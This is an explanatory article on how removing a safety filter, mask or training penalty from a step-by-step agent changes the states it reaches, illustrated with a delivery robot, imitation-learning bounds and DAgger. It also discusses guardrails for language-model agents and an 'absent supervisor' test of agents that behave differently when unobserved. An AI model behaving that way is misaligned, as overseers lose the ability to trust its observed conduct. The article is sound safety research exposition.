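# How removing a safety constraint changes the states a sequential agent reaches

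## What does it mean to remove a safety constraint from an agent that acts in steps?

A safety constraint on a sequential agent is a rule or mechanism that limits what the agent may do while it works through a task one action at a time. Engineers put such constraints on robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs, and more recently on language models that operate computers and call software tools. They may later want to know how much a constraint affects the agent, because it may be slowing the agent down or the agent may have become good enough to manage without it. The usual way to find out is an ablation, which means removing a single component from a system and looking at what changes. But when an agent acts in steps, people mean different things by removing the constraint, and they look for the change in different places.

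### States, policies and where a policy leads

A robot that delivers parcels in an office building is an agent that acts in steps. At each step it is in some state, which is everything about its situation that affects what happens next, such as its position, its battery charge, whether it still has the parcel, and which doors are open. It then takes an action, such as rolling a metre forward or turning left. The next state depends on the current state, the action, and chance events, such as a person stepping into the corridor. The robot's policy is the rule, often a trained neural network, that gives its action or action probabilities in each state. One delivery is an episode, and the number of steps in it is the horizon, T.

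Researchers often study this in environments small enough to inspect by eye. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of test environments with the same ingredients as the robot example. Each is a grid of at most ten by ten cells, where the agent can move left, right, up or down and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

Harm needs a number too. The cost is the harm or loss at each step, and J is its expected total over an episode. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the paper that introduced the imitation-learning algorithm DAgger, write C(s, a) for the expected immediate cost of action a in state s, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a policy π they then look at which states the agent is likely to be in at step 1, at step 2 and so on, if π has chosen every action up to that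 point. The average of these over all T steps is the state-visitation distribution, d_π. It gives how often the policy reaches each state when it runs by itself. The total cost is then

J(π) = T × (average of C(s, a), with states s drawn from d_π and actions a drawn from π).

In this formula, the policy picks the actions. Because earlier actions lead to later states, it also determines which states the formula averages over.

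We could estimate d_π by sending the robot on a thousand deliveries, recording its state at every step, and counting how often each state appears. Maybe a third of the entries would be in the main corridor and a twentieth in the lift. We usually have to estimate d_π this way. Ross and colleagues assume that the workings of the environment are unknown and complex, in which case nobody can calculate d_π from the policy alone, and we can sample it only by running the policy.

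### How constraints act

Suppose the building has a stairwell, and the owner wants the robot to stay out of it. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give a general way to express such a rule for agents that learn through trial, error and reward, which is called reinforcement learning (RL). They leave the policy unchanged and place a second function between it and the world. This function takes the state and the policy, and gives the probability that each action actually happens. If it leaves every choice unchanged, the result is an ordinary agent. Langlois and Everitt call the original policy the virtual policy and the resulting behaviour the empirical policy.

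The constrained agent is the whole system, including the constraint, and the unconstrained agent is what remains after the constraint is removed. Many constraints are filters, which are external mechanisms that check each proposed action and block or replace some of them. An intervention is each instance of a filter blocking or replacing an action. What happens right after an intervention varies a good deal, and so do the states the agent reaches afterward.

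The crudest option is to end the episode when the robot heads for the stairs, which leaves no record of what would have happened next. *ToolSafe* (2026) calls guardrails that treat language-model agents this way "detect-and-abort". One of the gridworlds has a cell that interrupts the agent half of the time and holds it there until the episode ends. Simulations often have a similar cut-off for practical reasons. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) ends a pendulum-balancing episode once the pendulum tips more than one radian from upright, because otherwise the agent would also have to learn to swing it back up.

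A filter can also replace the action and let the run continue. In control engineering, run time assurance systems monitor a controller's output and modify it when it is unsafe. One common design switches to a backup controller when the agent is about to leave the set of states from which it can still be kept safe. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes action replacement from action projection. In action replacement, the substitute need not be related to the action the agent proposed. It can be a random safe action or the output of a failsafe controller. In action projection, the filter picks the safe action closest to the proposed one.

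Depending on which action the filter substitutes, the robot at the stairwell door might stop fully or swerve just wide enough to miss the doorway. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes software that lets the user choose the substitute. The paper defines a shield as a filter computed from a formal model of the environment. Its post-shield, which acts after the agent has chosen, can fall back on braking, doing nothing, the least risky action available, or the safe action with the highest estimated value. Each option puts the robot somewhere slightly different one step later, so a description of the filter is incomplete unless it includes the substitute action.

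A mask works before the agent chooses an action. A typical policy network gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four equally scored actions, each with probability 0.25. If one of them is invalid, the mask replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as minus one hundred million. That action's probability drops to practically zero, and the other three rise to about 0.33 each.

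Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield does the same job for safety. It allows only actions whose risk of eventually leading to an unsafe state is below a threshold, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky one. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents by deleting risky tools from the list before the agent picks one. A masked robot at the stairwell door doesn't have "go through" among its options, so its log contains no refusals. This makes the constraint look inactive even when it affects what the robot does at every door.

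A filter can also return an explanation when it refuses an action, which a language-model agent can read before trying again. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a guardrail can pass a proposed tool call, block it, or return corrective feedback, such as a note that a required parameter is missing. The agent revises its plan and retries up to a set limit. After that, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a human.

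The state changes during these retries even if nothing in the outside world does, because the refusal is now part of the text that the agent reads before its next choice. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), which presents a language for writing rules of this kind, treats the violation notice as one more observation from which the agent plans. The same rule could instead stop the run, ask the user, or carry out a predefined action, so two constraints with identical triggers can send the agent down quite different paths.

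A safety constraint can also take the form of a penalty during training. The robot loses reward each time it enters the stairwell, and it may learn to keep away. Krasowski and colleagues class this as a soft constraint, because the agent remains free to try everything and usually ends up with a safer policy, but without a formal guarantee. The same class includes constrained optimisation, where training maximises reward subject to limits that the designer sets. Either way, once training is over, the constraint exists only in the weights, the numbers that make up the network, so there is no separate part to remove. Some designs combine a penalty with a filter. In one of Hamilton and colleagues' set-ups, a filter corrects the agent during training, and the agent also receives a small penalty each time the filter intervenes.

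### Three experiments that share a name

When people report that they removed a constraint, they may have done any of three things.

Removing a safety constraint can mean switching off a filter without changing the agent's weights. Huang and Ontañón do this in their "masking removed" condition, where they train an agent with the mask and then evaluate it without one. Hamilton and colleagues test each trained agent with the filter on and with it off, and call an agent dependent on the filter if it needs the filter to behave safely and successfully. The question here is what one particular robot, already trained, would do if the stairwell rule failed.

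Retraining without the constraint shows what the constraint contributed to learning, but not what the first robot would do without its filter. Hamilton and colleagues make this comparison by also training agents that never had a filter, in the same environments and with the same starting and ending conditions. The second robot may have fallen down the stairs many times in simulation and learnt to avoid them, while the first never had the chance. Two training runs that differ only in their random numbers can also produce different policies, so Hamilton and colleagues train ten agents per configuration. If the constraint was a penalty, removing it requires some form of retraining.

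In the third kind of experiment, the agent can tell that the constraint is gone. Leike and colleagues' "absent supervisor" environment tests whether an agent's good conduct depends on information that it is under control. A coin flip at the start of each episode decides whether a supervisor is present, and the agent can see the result. Stepping on a certain tile brings a punishment only when the supervisor is there. The desired agent behaves the same in both cases, and Leike and colleagues compare one that doesn't to the diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes up the same environment for language-model agents. A robot could fail this test even if its filter had never intervened.

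An experimenter can run this third test by accident. Some of the guardrails in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) need extra parameters on the agent's tools, so the agent can see them and might behave differently as a result. The experimenters therefore show the agent the plain tools first. If it calls a tool that needs the extra parameters, they roll back to the moment before that decision and ask again with the longer version. In the vocabulary above, any sign that a constraint is in force belongs to the state. To measure the filter's own effect, an experimenter has to keep that sign the same in both conditions. Otherwise, the measurement also includes the effect of the sign on the agent's behaviour.

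### Two ways to look for the difference

Take the simplest of these experiments: same weights, filter off, no visible cue. There are still two ways to compare the agents.

A same-state comparison takes each state in the constrained agent's logs and compares what the constrained and unconstrained agents would do there. The disagreement rate, ε, is the average probability that the two agents choose different actions. The comparison takes little effort, and it is safe because the robot doesn't have to go near the stairs.

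A closed-loop comparison runs each agent by itself from the same starting points and compares the outcomes, including the total cost J. The two agents generally visit different states, and the difference between their state-visitation distributions is called the visitation shift.

People who build guardrails for language-model agents already make a related distinction between scoring a guardrail and running an agent through tasks. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) score guardrails on 324 single proposed actions and separately run agents through 45 complete tasks. They call the two levels "related but not interchangeable". *MobileGrail* (2026) pairs offline scoring of a guardrail with live runs, in which the same phone-operating agent attempts 110 tasks with and without the guardrail, and only the live runs can show which states the agent reaches without it.

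A same-state comparison holds fixed the distribution of states, which the constraint changes. It can therefore give a difference close to zero for two agents whose runs have little in common.

Suppose a delivery takes T = 100 steps and the filter intervenes only once, at step 40, to turn the robot away from the stairwell door. In the constrained robot's log, the two agents disagree in one state out of a hundred, so ε is 0.01. The unconstrained robot goes through the door and spends the remaining 60 steps on the stairs. Sixty per cent of its states are therefore missing from the log, and ε stays at 0.01 whatever the robot does in them, even if it falls.

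The claim is only about what can happen. If the door opened onto a shallow cupboard and the robot backed out after two steps, the closed-loop comparison would show little that the same-state comparison had missed. How much the two comparisons differ depends on what is behind the door, where the constrained robot has never been.

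## Why does comparing actions in the constrained agent's states miss the effect?

A short algebraic derivation shows exactly how much of the effect a same-state comparison misses. It holds for any kind of constraint, as long as removing the constraint doesn't change the environment or how costs are counted.

### Splitting the cost difference in two

Call the constrained agent c and the unconstrained agent u. Let d_c(s, t) be the probability that c is in state s at step t, and let C_c(s) be the average immediate cost of what c does there, after any correction by the filter. Define d_u(s, t) and C_u(s) in the same way for u. Each agent's total cost is then a sum over all steps t from 1 to T and all states s:

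J(c) = Σ d_c(s, t) × C_c(s)

J(u) = Σ d_u(s, t) × C_u(s)

Now take a hybrid sum, Σ d_c(s, t) × C_u(s), which combines the constrained agent's states with the unconstrained agent's costs. Adding it to the difference J(u) − J(c) and subtracting it again changes nothing, but it lets us regroup the terms:

J(u) − J(c) = Σ d_c(s, t) × [C_u(s) − C_c(s)] + Σ [d_u(s, t) − d_c(s, t)] × C_u(s)

The sum with d_c in front is the same-state term. It measures how much more cost the unconstrained agent's next action would incur in the constrained agent's states. The other sum, the visitation term, is the visitation shift weighted by the unconstrained agent's cost in each state. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), a paper on training agents under safety limits, uses a more general form of this algebra to bound how far a new policy's reward or cost can differ from the old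 policy's.

We could also have built the hybrid sum from the unconstrained agent's states and the constrained agent's costs. The total would be the same, but the sizes of the two terms would change. The version above fits the usual situation, in which the experimenter has only the constrained agent's logs.

A same-state comparison can measure the same-state term if the experimenter knows the immediate harm from each action. Often it measures only the disagreement rate, which is cruder because it counts harmless and disastrous differences equally. Neither measurement includes any of the visitation term.

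A similar gap exists for language models that only answer single prompts. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) compares a model's average loss on a fixed set of candidate responses with its average loss on responses it writes itself, and shows that the gap can't exceed a multiple of the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. Both tests use the same prompts, so the model's answers don't affect which prompt comes next, whereas a sequential agent's actions affect which states it reaches next.

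### A shortcut with no way back

Suppose the delivery robot's episode lasts T = 100 steps and begins in a normal state. Every normal state offers a shortcut, which the filter blocks. Without the filter, the robot takes the shortcut with probability 0.01 in each normal state and otherwise does exactly what the constrained robot does. No action in a normal state, including the shortcut, incurs a penalty. But one step after taking the shortcut, the robot is in a region it cannot leave, where every action incurs a penalty of 1.

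The constrained robot never takes the shortcut, so its log contains only normal states and J(c) is 0. In those states, the unconstrained robot's next action causes no harm either, so the same-state term is also 0. The disagreement rate is 0.01. A reader would probably conclude from these results that the filter rarely changes the robot's action and prevents no harm when it does.

Now let the unconstrained robot run by itself. It is still in a normal state at step t only if it has passed up the shortcut t − 1 times, which has probability 0.99^(t−1). The probability that it is in the region is therefore 1 − 0.99^(t−1). That is 0 at step 1, 0.01 at step 2, about 0.39 at step 50 and about 0.63 at step 100. Since each step in the region costs 1, the expected total cost is the sum of these probabilities:

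J(u) = Σ [1 − 0.99^(t−1)] = 100 − (1 − 0.99^100) / 0.01 ≈ 36.6

The visitation term accounts for the entire effect. The average also combines very different runs. In about 37 out of 100, the robot never takes the shortcut and the cost is zero, while in the other 63 the cost averages about 58.

Now suppose everything else stays the same, but after each step in the region the robot returns to a normal state with probability 0.5, whichever agent is in control. If x is the probability of being in the region at one step, the probability at the next step is 0.5x + 0.01(1 − x). This settles within a few steps at 0.01/0.51, or just under 2 per cent. The expected cost over the episode is then about 1.9.

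The true effect of the filter is 36.6 in one building and 1.9 in the other. The constrained robot's log is the same in both because that robot never enters the region. The unconstrained robot's action probabilities in the logged states are also the same. No calculation that uses only the log and these probabilities can tell the buildings apart, however many deliveries the log covers. To tell them apart, the experimenter needs information about what lies beyond the shortcut, from a simulator, a map, or a run that goes there.

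The no-exit version is an old example in imitation learning, where a learner tries to copy an expert. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) calls it Cliff and describes it as folklore. A single mistake puts the learner in an absorbing state, which it can never leave. The paper uses Cliff to explain why comparing rewards collected over whole runs can reveal more than comparing actions. When the learner falls off the cliff, the comparison over whole runs includes the mistaken action and every remaining step at the bottom. A comparison in the expert's states can include only the mistaken action, because the expert never falls.

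A similar problem occurs during training. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) describes a chain of states with the goal at the right-hand end, where two of the three actions lead left and one leads right. With a chain of length 50, an agent that picks actions at random needs about 10^15 steps on average to reach the goal. Until then, any sensible estimate of how changing the policy would affect the reward is zero, because the agent has only seen states without reward.

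### Following each action to the end of the episode

A possible fix is to score actions by their total cost over time instead of their immediate cost. For example, stepping through a door onto the stairs may have no immediate cost but a large later cost. That later cost depends on which policy controls the robot after the step, so computing the score requires a second policy.

Let Q_c(s, a) be the expected cost from the current step to the end of the episode if the robot takes action a in state s and the constrained agent c makes all later decisions. Let Q_u(s, a) be the same quantity when the unconstrained agent u makes the later decisions. Both also depend on how many steps are left, which the notation leaves out. Q_c(s, u) means Q_c(s, a) where a is the action u chooses in s, and Q_c(s, c) is the same for the action c chooses.

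The performance difference lemma uses these scores to calculate J(u) − J(c) exactly. Kakade and Langford proved the best-known version. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), who build an imitation-learning algorithm on the lemma in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, also credit Howard's 1960 work. Kakade and Langford state the lemma for rewards in episodes of unlimited length, with a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. For costs and a fixed horizon, the lemma has two forms.

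With the unconstrained agent's states and the constrained agent in charge afterwards:

J(u) − J(c) = Σ over steps of the average of [Q_c(s, u) − Q_c(s, c)], with s drawn from u's states at that step

With the constrained agent's states and the unconstrained agent in charge afterwards:

J(u) − J(c) = Σ over steps of the average of [Q_u(s, u) − Q_u(s, c)], with s drawn from c's states at that step

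Swamy and colleagues give both forms for a fixed horizon, and *Dual Approximation Policy Optimization* (2024) gives both for the discounted case. In the course notes *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, Sun (2021) proves the discounted lemma by separating off one step at a time and leaves the fixed-horizon case as an exercise.

A short way to derive J(u) − J(c) is to let the unconstrained agent control the first k steps of an episode and the constrained agent the rest, which is essentially what Ross and colleagues do in one of their proofs. The average cost is J(c) when k = 0 and J(u) when k = 100. Raising k from 39 to 40 changes only which agent acts at step 40. The unconstrained agent controls the first 39 steps either way, so the robot arrives at step 40 in one of u's states, and the constrained agent controls every step from 41 onwards. The effect of the change is therefore Q_c(s,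 u) − Q_c(s, c), averaged over u's states at step 40. Adding up these averages for all hundred increases in k gives J(u) − J(c).

The other form reverses the order of the relay, so the constrained agent runs first and the unconstrained agent finishes. The robot then arrives at each handover in one of c's states, and Q_u is the score for the action taken there. The argument fails if the state leaves out something relevant, such as a low battery, because two runs that seem to be in the same state at the handover could then continue differently.

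We can check both forms on the shortcut with no exit. If the robot takes the shortcut at step t, it incurs a cost of 1 at each of the remaining 100 − t steps. If it doesn't take the shortcut and the constrained agent acts from then on, the cost is 0. The unconstrained robot is in a normal state at step t with probability 0.99^(t−1), and takes the shortcut there with probability 0.01. Inside the region, every action leads to the same cost, so those states contribute nothing. The total is Σ 0.99^(t−1) × 0.01 × (100 − t), or 36.6.

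In the form that uses the constrained agent's states, taking the shortcut at step 1 leads to a cost of 99. Passing it up this time leads to an expected cost of about 36.0, because the unconstrained robot stays in control and may take the shortcut later. The difference is about 63.0, and the unconstrained robot takes the shortcut with probability 0.01, so step 1 contributes 0.63. Step t contributes 1 − 0.99^(100−t), which is smaller for later steps because there is less time left in which the two branches can differ. The hundred contributions again add up to 36.6.

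### The constrained agent's states can be enough

This second calculation gave the right answer using only states from the constrained robot's log, so a same-state comparison fails mostly because it stops after a single action, not because of the states it uses. An experimenter could sample the quantity that the lemma requires by comparing two runs from a logged state, one in which the robot is unconstrained from the start and one in which the filter corrects the first action before the robot continues unconstrained.

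But the log doesn't contain that quantity. The 99 in the calculation came from the rule that the region has no exit and gives a penalty of 1 per step. In the building where the robot can get out, the same action in the same logged state has a penalty of only about 2. The missing states therefore still affect the result, but through the score that we average instead of the distribution that we average over.

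Achiam and colleagues mention this equality in a remark but don't use it. Their algorithm has to compare many candidate policies, and they consider it too much computation to work out the future value of every state under each one. That objection is weaker for a removal test, which has only one unconstrained agent to evaluate. But the test still requires finding out what that agent does in states the filter kept it from reaching, and the filter may have been there to prevent that behavior.

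Swamy and colleagues run into the same difficulty in imitation learning, where the expert corresponds to the constrained agent and the learner to the unconstrained one. The form of the lemma that uses the expert's states can work from recorded demonstrations, without running the learner. But nobody knows the learner's future rewards in advance, so their method has to guard against a very large set of possibilities for those rewards. They write that this set must capture "both the dynamics of the MDP and the choices of any policy", where an MDP (Markov decision process) is the standard model of an environment with states, actions and rewards. The form that uses the learner's states needs a smaller set, but it requires running the learner and having the expert available to show what it would have done in the states the learner reached.

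Combining the convenient half of each form does not, in general, give J(u) − J(c). In this combination, the states come from the constrained agent's log, the unconstrained agent chooses one action, and the constrained agent then takes over again. This is fairly safe, and the constrained agent's future costs are the easier ones to learn about. For the shortcut with no exit, however, it gives Σ 0.01 × (100 − t), which is 49.5.

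| Quantity | No exit | Exit with probability 0.5 per step |
|---|---|---|
| True difference, J(u) − J(c) | 36.6 | 1.92 |
| Constrained agent's states, immediate cost only | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained agent's states, one unconstrained action, then the constrained agent | 49.5 | 1.96 |
| Unconstrained agent's states, one unconstrained action, then the constrained agent | 36.6 | 1.92 |
| Constrained agent's states, one unconstrained action, then the unconstrained agent | 36.6 | 1.92 |

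The figure of 49.5 is too high because it includes harm that can't all happen in one run. It adds the full harm of a shortcut at step 10 to that of another at step 50, although a robot that took the first would be stuck and could never take the second. When the robot can get out quickly, the overlap is small and the estimate of 1.96 is nearly right.

Kakade and Langford showed when this combination works. They consider a new policy that follows the old one most of the time and a different one with a small probability α at each step. For very small α, the change in performance is proportional to α, and scores taken in the old policy's states give the correct proportion. The error grows with the square of α. The shortcut example has this form, since the unconstrained robot behaves like the constrained one except for a small chance of taking the shortcut. If that chance is 0.001, the combined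 estimate is 4.95 and the true value is about 4.79. At 0.01, the estimate is 49.5 and the true value is 36.6. At 0.1, the estimate is 495, although the maximum for an episode is 99, and the true value is about 90.

Achiam and colleagues use this kind of estimate in training, but they control the error by limiting how far each update can move the policy. Switching off a filter has no such limit, because the unconstrained agent differs from the constrained one by however much the filter was changing the agent's actions.

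Kakade and Langford call the underlying problem a "measure mismatch". The effect of a small change to a policy depends on scores averaged over the old policy's states, while the full difference between two policies depends on scores averaged over the new policy's states. Their bound on how far a policy can fall short of the best one contains the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and how often the current policy does. If we treat the unconstrained robot's policy as the best one and the constrained robot's as the current one, this ratio is infinite because the constrained robot never enters the region, so the bound guarantees nothing.

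### Too low, too high, or the wrong sign

In the shortcut example, looking only at immediate costs made the filter seem useless. The opposite mistake is just as possible, and the way the filter works can cause it.

Suppose the constrained robot reaches a door at step 41 and its policy chooses to go through, but the filter makes it stop instead. The robot stays at the door and this repeats at every step until the episode ends, so the log shows 60 interventions and a disagreement rate of 0.6. Suppose also that going through scratches the door, which counts as 1 unit of damage, and that the corridor behind it is harmless. The same-state term counts a scratch at each of the 60 steps, for a total of 60. Without the filter, the robot would have gone through once and caused 1 unit of damage. The visitation term is −59 because the unconstrained robot spends one step at the door, while the constrained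 one spends 60.

The conclusion reverses if standing in the doorway carries a penalty of 0.1 per step because people have to walk round the robot. The constrained robot then incurs a total penalty of 6 and the unconstrained one still incurs 1, so removing the filter would reduce the penalty by 5. But the same-state term is 60 × (1 − 0.1) = 54, which would make the filter look very valuable.

Putting the constrained agent back in charge after one action can also underestimate the harm. Suppose the shortcut leads into a small lobby, which adds no cost, and the lobby leads into the region with no exit. The unconstrained robot always continues through the lobby, but the constrained robot would turn round if placed there. A test that allows only one unconstrained action before restoring the filter would therefore find no harm, because the robot must deviate twice in a row to enter the region with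 no exit. When the unconstrained robot runs by itself, the expected cost is about 36.0.

The disagreement rate is an even weaker guide to harm. Two robots might prefer opposite sides of every corridor, disagree at almost every step, and still deliver all their parcels safely. They could also take different routes and share hardly any states after the first turn. The visitation shift would then be nearly complete, but J could be the same for both. The shift adds to the difference in J only when the states that u visits more often have higher costs than the states it visits less often.

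In imitation learning, Viano and colleagues distinguish methods that copy an expert's actions from methods that only try to match the expert's total reward. Reward-matching methods can ignore choices that don't affect the outcome, and can match the expert's reward without visiting the same states. In their experiments, learners with much smaller networks than the expert's came closer to its reward when they could both ignore such choices and query the expert about states they had reached. DAgger, which also queries the expert about those states but tries to copy its actions, did worse with these small networks.

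How much a disagreement adds to the total cost depends heavily on how easily the robot can recover. In the proof with the relay runs, Ross and colleagues consider an expert that takes over after a mistake. If the expert gets back to its usual states within a few steps, the extra cost per disagreement stays roughly constant regardless of episode length. If it can't get back, a single disagreement may add as much cost as all the remaining steps together, and in the worst case the total grows with the square of the horizon. In the shortcut example, the disagreement rate is 0.01 with or without an exit, but one disagreement at step 1 adds 99 to the cost without an exit and about 2 with one.

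## How large can the missed effect become?

The shortcut example gave an effect of 36.6 in one building and 1.9 in another, although the constrained robot's log was the same in both. We can't tell from the log which number is right, but the log does limit how large the effect can be. Researchers in imitation learning derived this limit to find out how badly a learner can do if it copies an expert almost perfectly in the situations the expert meets.

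### A bound from the first disagreement

The analysis in Ross and Bagnell (2010), *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a learner's errors compound, so that the guarantee on its extra cost worsens with the square of the horizon. Ross and colleagues restate this as a theorem. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and ε is the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the expert's states. Then

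J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The proof works for any two policies in the same environment, so we can substitute the constrained agent for the expert and the unconstrained agent for the learner.

Suppose both robots start a delivery from the same place and meet the same chance events. For example, the same person steps into the corridor at the same moment in both runs. As long as the robots choose the same actions, they stay in the same states. Their first disagreement, if any, therefore happens in a state that the constrained robot also reaches. Let ε_t be the probability that they would choose different actions in the constrained robot's state at step t. The probability that they first disagree at step t is then at most ε_t.

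Before that step, the two runs cost the same. From that step on, the proof assumes the worst, which is that the unconstrained robot pays 1 at every step and the constrained robot pays nothing. That leaves T − t + 1 steps, counting the one where they disagree, so

J(unconstrained) − J(constrained) ≤ Σ ε_t × (T − t + 1) ≤ T × Σ ε_t = T²ε

The last equality holds because ε is the average of the ε_t, so the ε_t sum to Tε. Mathematicians call this a coupling argument because it ties two random processes together to compare them.

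Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, derive the same bound by sorting whole runs. A run is good if the two policies are identical in every state along it, and bad otherwise. Good runs are equally likely under both policies, so they contribute nothing to the difference. Bad runs make up at most a fraction Tε of the expert's runs, and each accounts for a loss of at most T.

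When the agents choose their actions at random, the argument requires them to share their random draws as far as possible. If they drew independently, two identical agents choosing among four equally likely actions would differ three times out of four. With shared draws, the probability that the agents choose different actions is the total variation distance between their action probabilities. If a mask removes one of four equally likely actions, this distance is 0.25, the original probability of the removed action.

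The effect can reach the full T²ε. Ross and Bagnell constructed an example in which the learner's expected loss is (1 − εT) × J(expert) + T²ε, the same as for a learner that goes wrong at the first step with probability εT and then loses 1 at every step. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, it goes wrong in one run out of ten and loses 100 each time, so the expected loss is 10. If the same number of disagreements were spread evenly over the episode, many would come too late to do much damage, and the middle expression in the proof would give about 5.

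### Copying the previous digit

Kääriäinen gave another example in 2006, which Ross and colleagues quote. A program predicts the next item in a sequence from the previous one. During training, it always sees the correct previous item, and it makes a mistake with probability ε. When it is used for real, it has to read its own previous output. The expected number of mistakes over T items is then

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / (4ε) + 1/2

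To see where such a formula can come from, suppose that each item is 0 or 1 and the correct sequence repeats the same digit throughout. The program copies the digit it reads, but with probability 0.01 it slips and writes the other one. If it always reads the correct digit, it makes 1 mistake in 100 steps on average. If it reads its own output, then after a slip it copies the wrong digit until it slips again. The probability that it is wrong at step t is (1 − 0.98^t)/2, which is 0.01 at step 1, about 0.09 at step 10 and about 0.43 at step 100. Adding up the probabilities for all 100 steps gives 28.7 mistakes on average, about 29 times as many as when it always reads the correct digit.

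| Steps, T | Error rate, ε | Expected mistakes when reading the correct digit, Tε | Expected mistakes when reading its own output | Bound, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 17.7 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |

Doubling the sequence length from 100 to 200 at an error rate of 0.001 doubles the number of slips but nearly quadruples the number of mistakes. The growth slows in longer sequences because the program can't be wrong more than half the time on average.

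A constrained robot's log resembles the training condition in this example. The filter corrects every slip immediately, so the next logged state always follows from a corrected action. Counting interventions gives the example's figure of 1, but removing the filter may give 29.

### What the bound means for a removed constraint

If the two agents never disagree in any state that the constrained agent can reach, then ε is 0 and removing the constraint has no effect, however differently the agents might behave in states it cannot reach. For a filter on an agent with fixed weights, this means the filter would never intervene. But the condition covers every state that has any chance of occurring, including rare ones that a few hundred deliveries may not have produced.

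The guarantee weakens quickly as ε rises above zero. The effect can't exceed T in an episode of T steps, so the bound T²ε is uninformative once ε reaches 1/T, which corresponds to an average of one disagreement per episode. For a 100-step delivery, the bound is 1 at ε = 0.0001, 10 at 0.001 and 100 at 0.01. An agreement rate of 99 per cent therefore doesn't, on its own, rule out any effect possible in a 100-step delivery. For a 1,000-step delivery, ε would have to be no more than one in a million to guarantee an effect of at most 1.

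The same argument also limits how much harm the constraint can cause. After the first disagreement, the constrained robot might incur a loss of 1 at every remaining step, so the difference can't fall below −T²ε. The robot that stood in a doorway for 60 steps was in this situation. The bound limits the size of the effect but doesn't determine its sign.

The bound grows with the square of the horizon because a longer episode gives more opportunities for a first disagreement and leaves more steps in which that disagreement can do harm. If the only possible harm is a crash that counts as 1 and ends the episode, the number of remaining steps no longer matters. The effect is then at most the probability of ever disagreeing, which is at most Tε. Counting each crash once therefore gives a much stronger guarantee from the same log than counting every step spent in a dangerous area.

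### DAgger and the learner's own states

In imitation learning, the usual remedy is to measure errors in the states that the learner itself reaches. One early method, which Ross and colleagues describe, trains a separate policy for each step, using the states to which the earlier policies lead. This becomes impractical in long episodes, since a 1,000-step task would need 1,000 policies trained one after another. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, trains a single policy in rounds:

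1. The expert performs the task, and the algorithm records every state together with the expert's action.
2. The algorithm trains a policy to copy the expert on these records.
3. The new policy performs the task. For every state it reaches, the expert supplies the action it would have taken there, and the algorithm adds these pairs to the records.
4. The algorithm trains the next policy on all the records so far and goes back to step 3. After the last round, it keeps the policy that does best in validation.

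The expert can take over some steps in the early rounds, because the first policies make many mistakes and reach states that later policies won't. But the simplest version, in which the expert acts only in the first round, often worked best in practice.

Ross and colleagues also give a bound for a policy whose disagreement rate is known in its own states. From here on, the letter u, which stood for the unconstrained agent in the previous section, stands for recoverability. This is the most that one deviating action can add to the cost-to-go, in any state the learner reaches, if the expert takes over afterwards. For constraint removal, the bound becomes

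J(unconstrained) ≤ J(constrained) + uTε, with ε measured in the unconstrained agent's states

The proof is the relay argument from the previous section. Handing one more step to the unconstrained agent changes the total only if the two agents disagree at that step, and then it adds at most u. Ross and colleagues show that running DAgger for a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT is enough to produce a policy whose extra cost is at most uTε plus a constant. The term ε is the lowest error that any available policy could have achieved on the states collected over all the rounds. This result assumes unlimited runs in each round. If the runs are limited, the required number of rounds grows with u²T².

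The algorithm returns a policy that has already visited these states, so it has no hidden region like the one behind the shortcut. A removal test can use the third step without any training, by running the unconstrained agent alone while the filter only records what it would have done. An experimenter who can do this can also measure the unconstrained agent's cost directly and no longer needs a bound. The disagreement rate during the run helps to explain that cost, for instance by showing whether the agent departed from the constrained agent's behaviour once or repeatedly.

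### Recovery decides between linear and quadratic growth

For a fixed ε, uTε grows linearly with T if u stays the same as episodes get longer, and quadratically if u grows in proportion to T. Which happens depends on how quickly the constrained agent can recover. Suppose a deviation adds 1 to the cost at first, and this extra cost shrinks by a fixed proportion at every step. If it halves each time, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., or about 2. If it shrinks by 10 per cent per step, the total is about 10. At 1 per cent per step, the total is about 100, which is no longer small compared with the length of most episodes.

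A low u doesn't guarantee a small effect, though, because its definition assumes that the constrained agent takes over after the deviation. Suppose the unconstrained robot enters a side corridor with probability 0.01 at each step, and each step there adds a cost of 1 because the robot blocks a fire exit. The constrained robot would leave at the first opportunity, so one deviation adds at most 1 and u is 1. But the unconstrained robot stays until the end of the episode, so its expected cost over 100 steps is 36.6, the same as for the shortcut with no exit. The disagreement rate is 0.01 in the states the constrained robot reaches and about 0.37 in the states the unconstrained robot reaches. With the second rate, uTε is 37.2, close to the actual expected cost, but with the first it is only 1, which would wrongly imply that the effect is at most 1.

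The effect stays small only if deviations are easy to undo and the unconstrained agent actually returns to behaviour that the constraint would have allowed.

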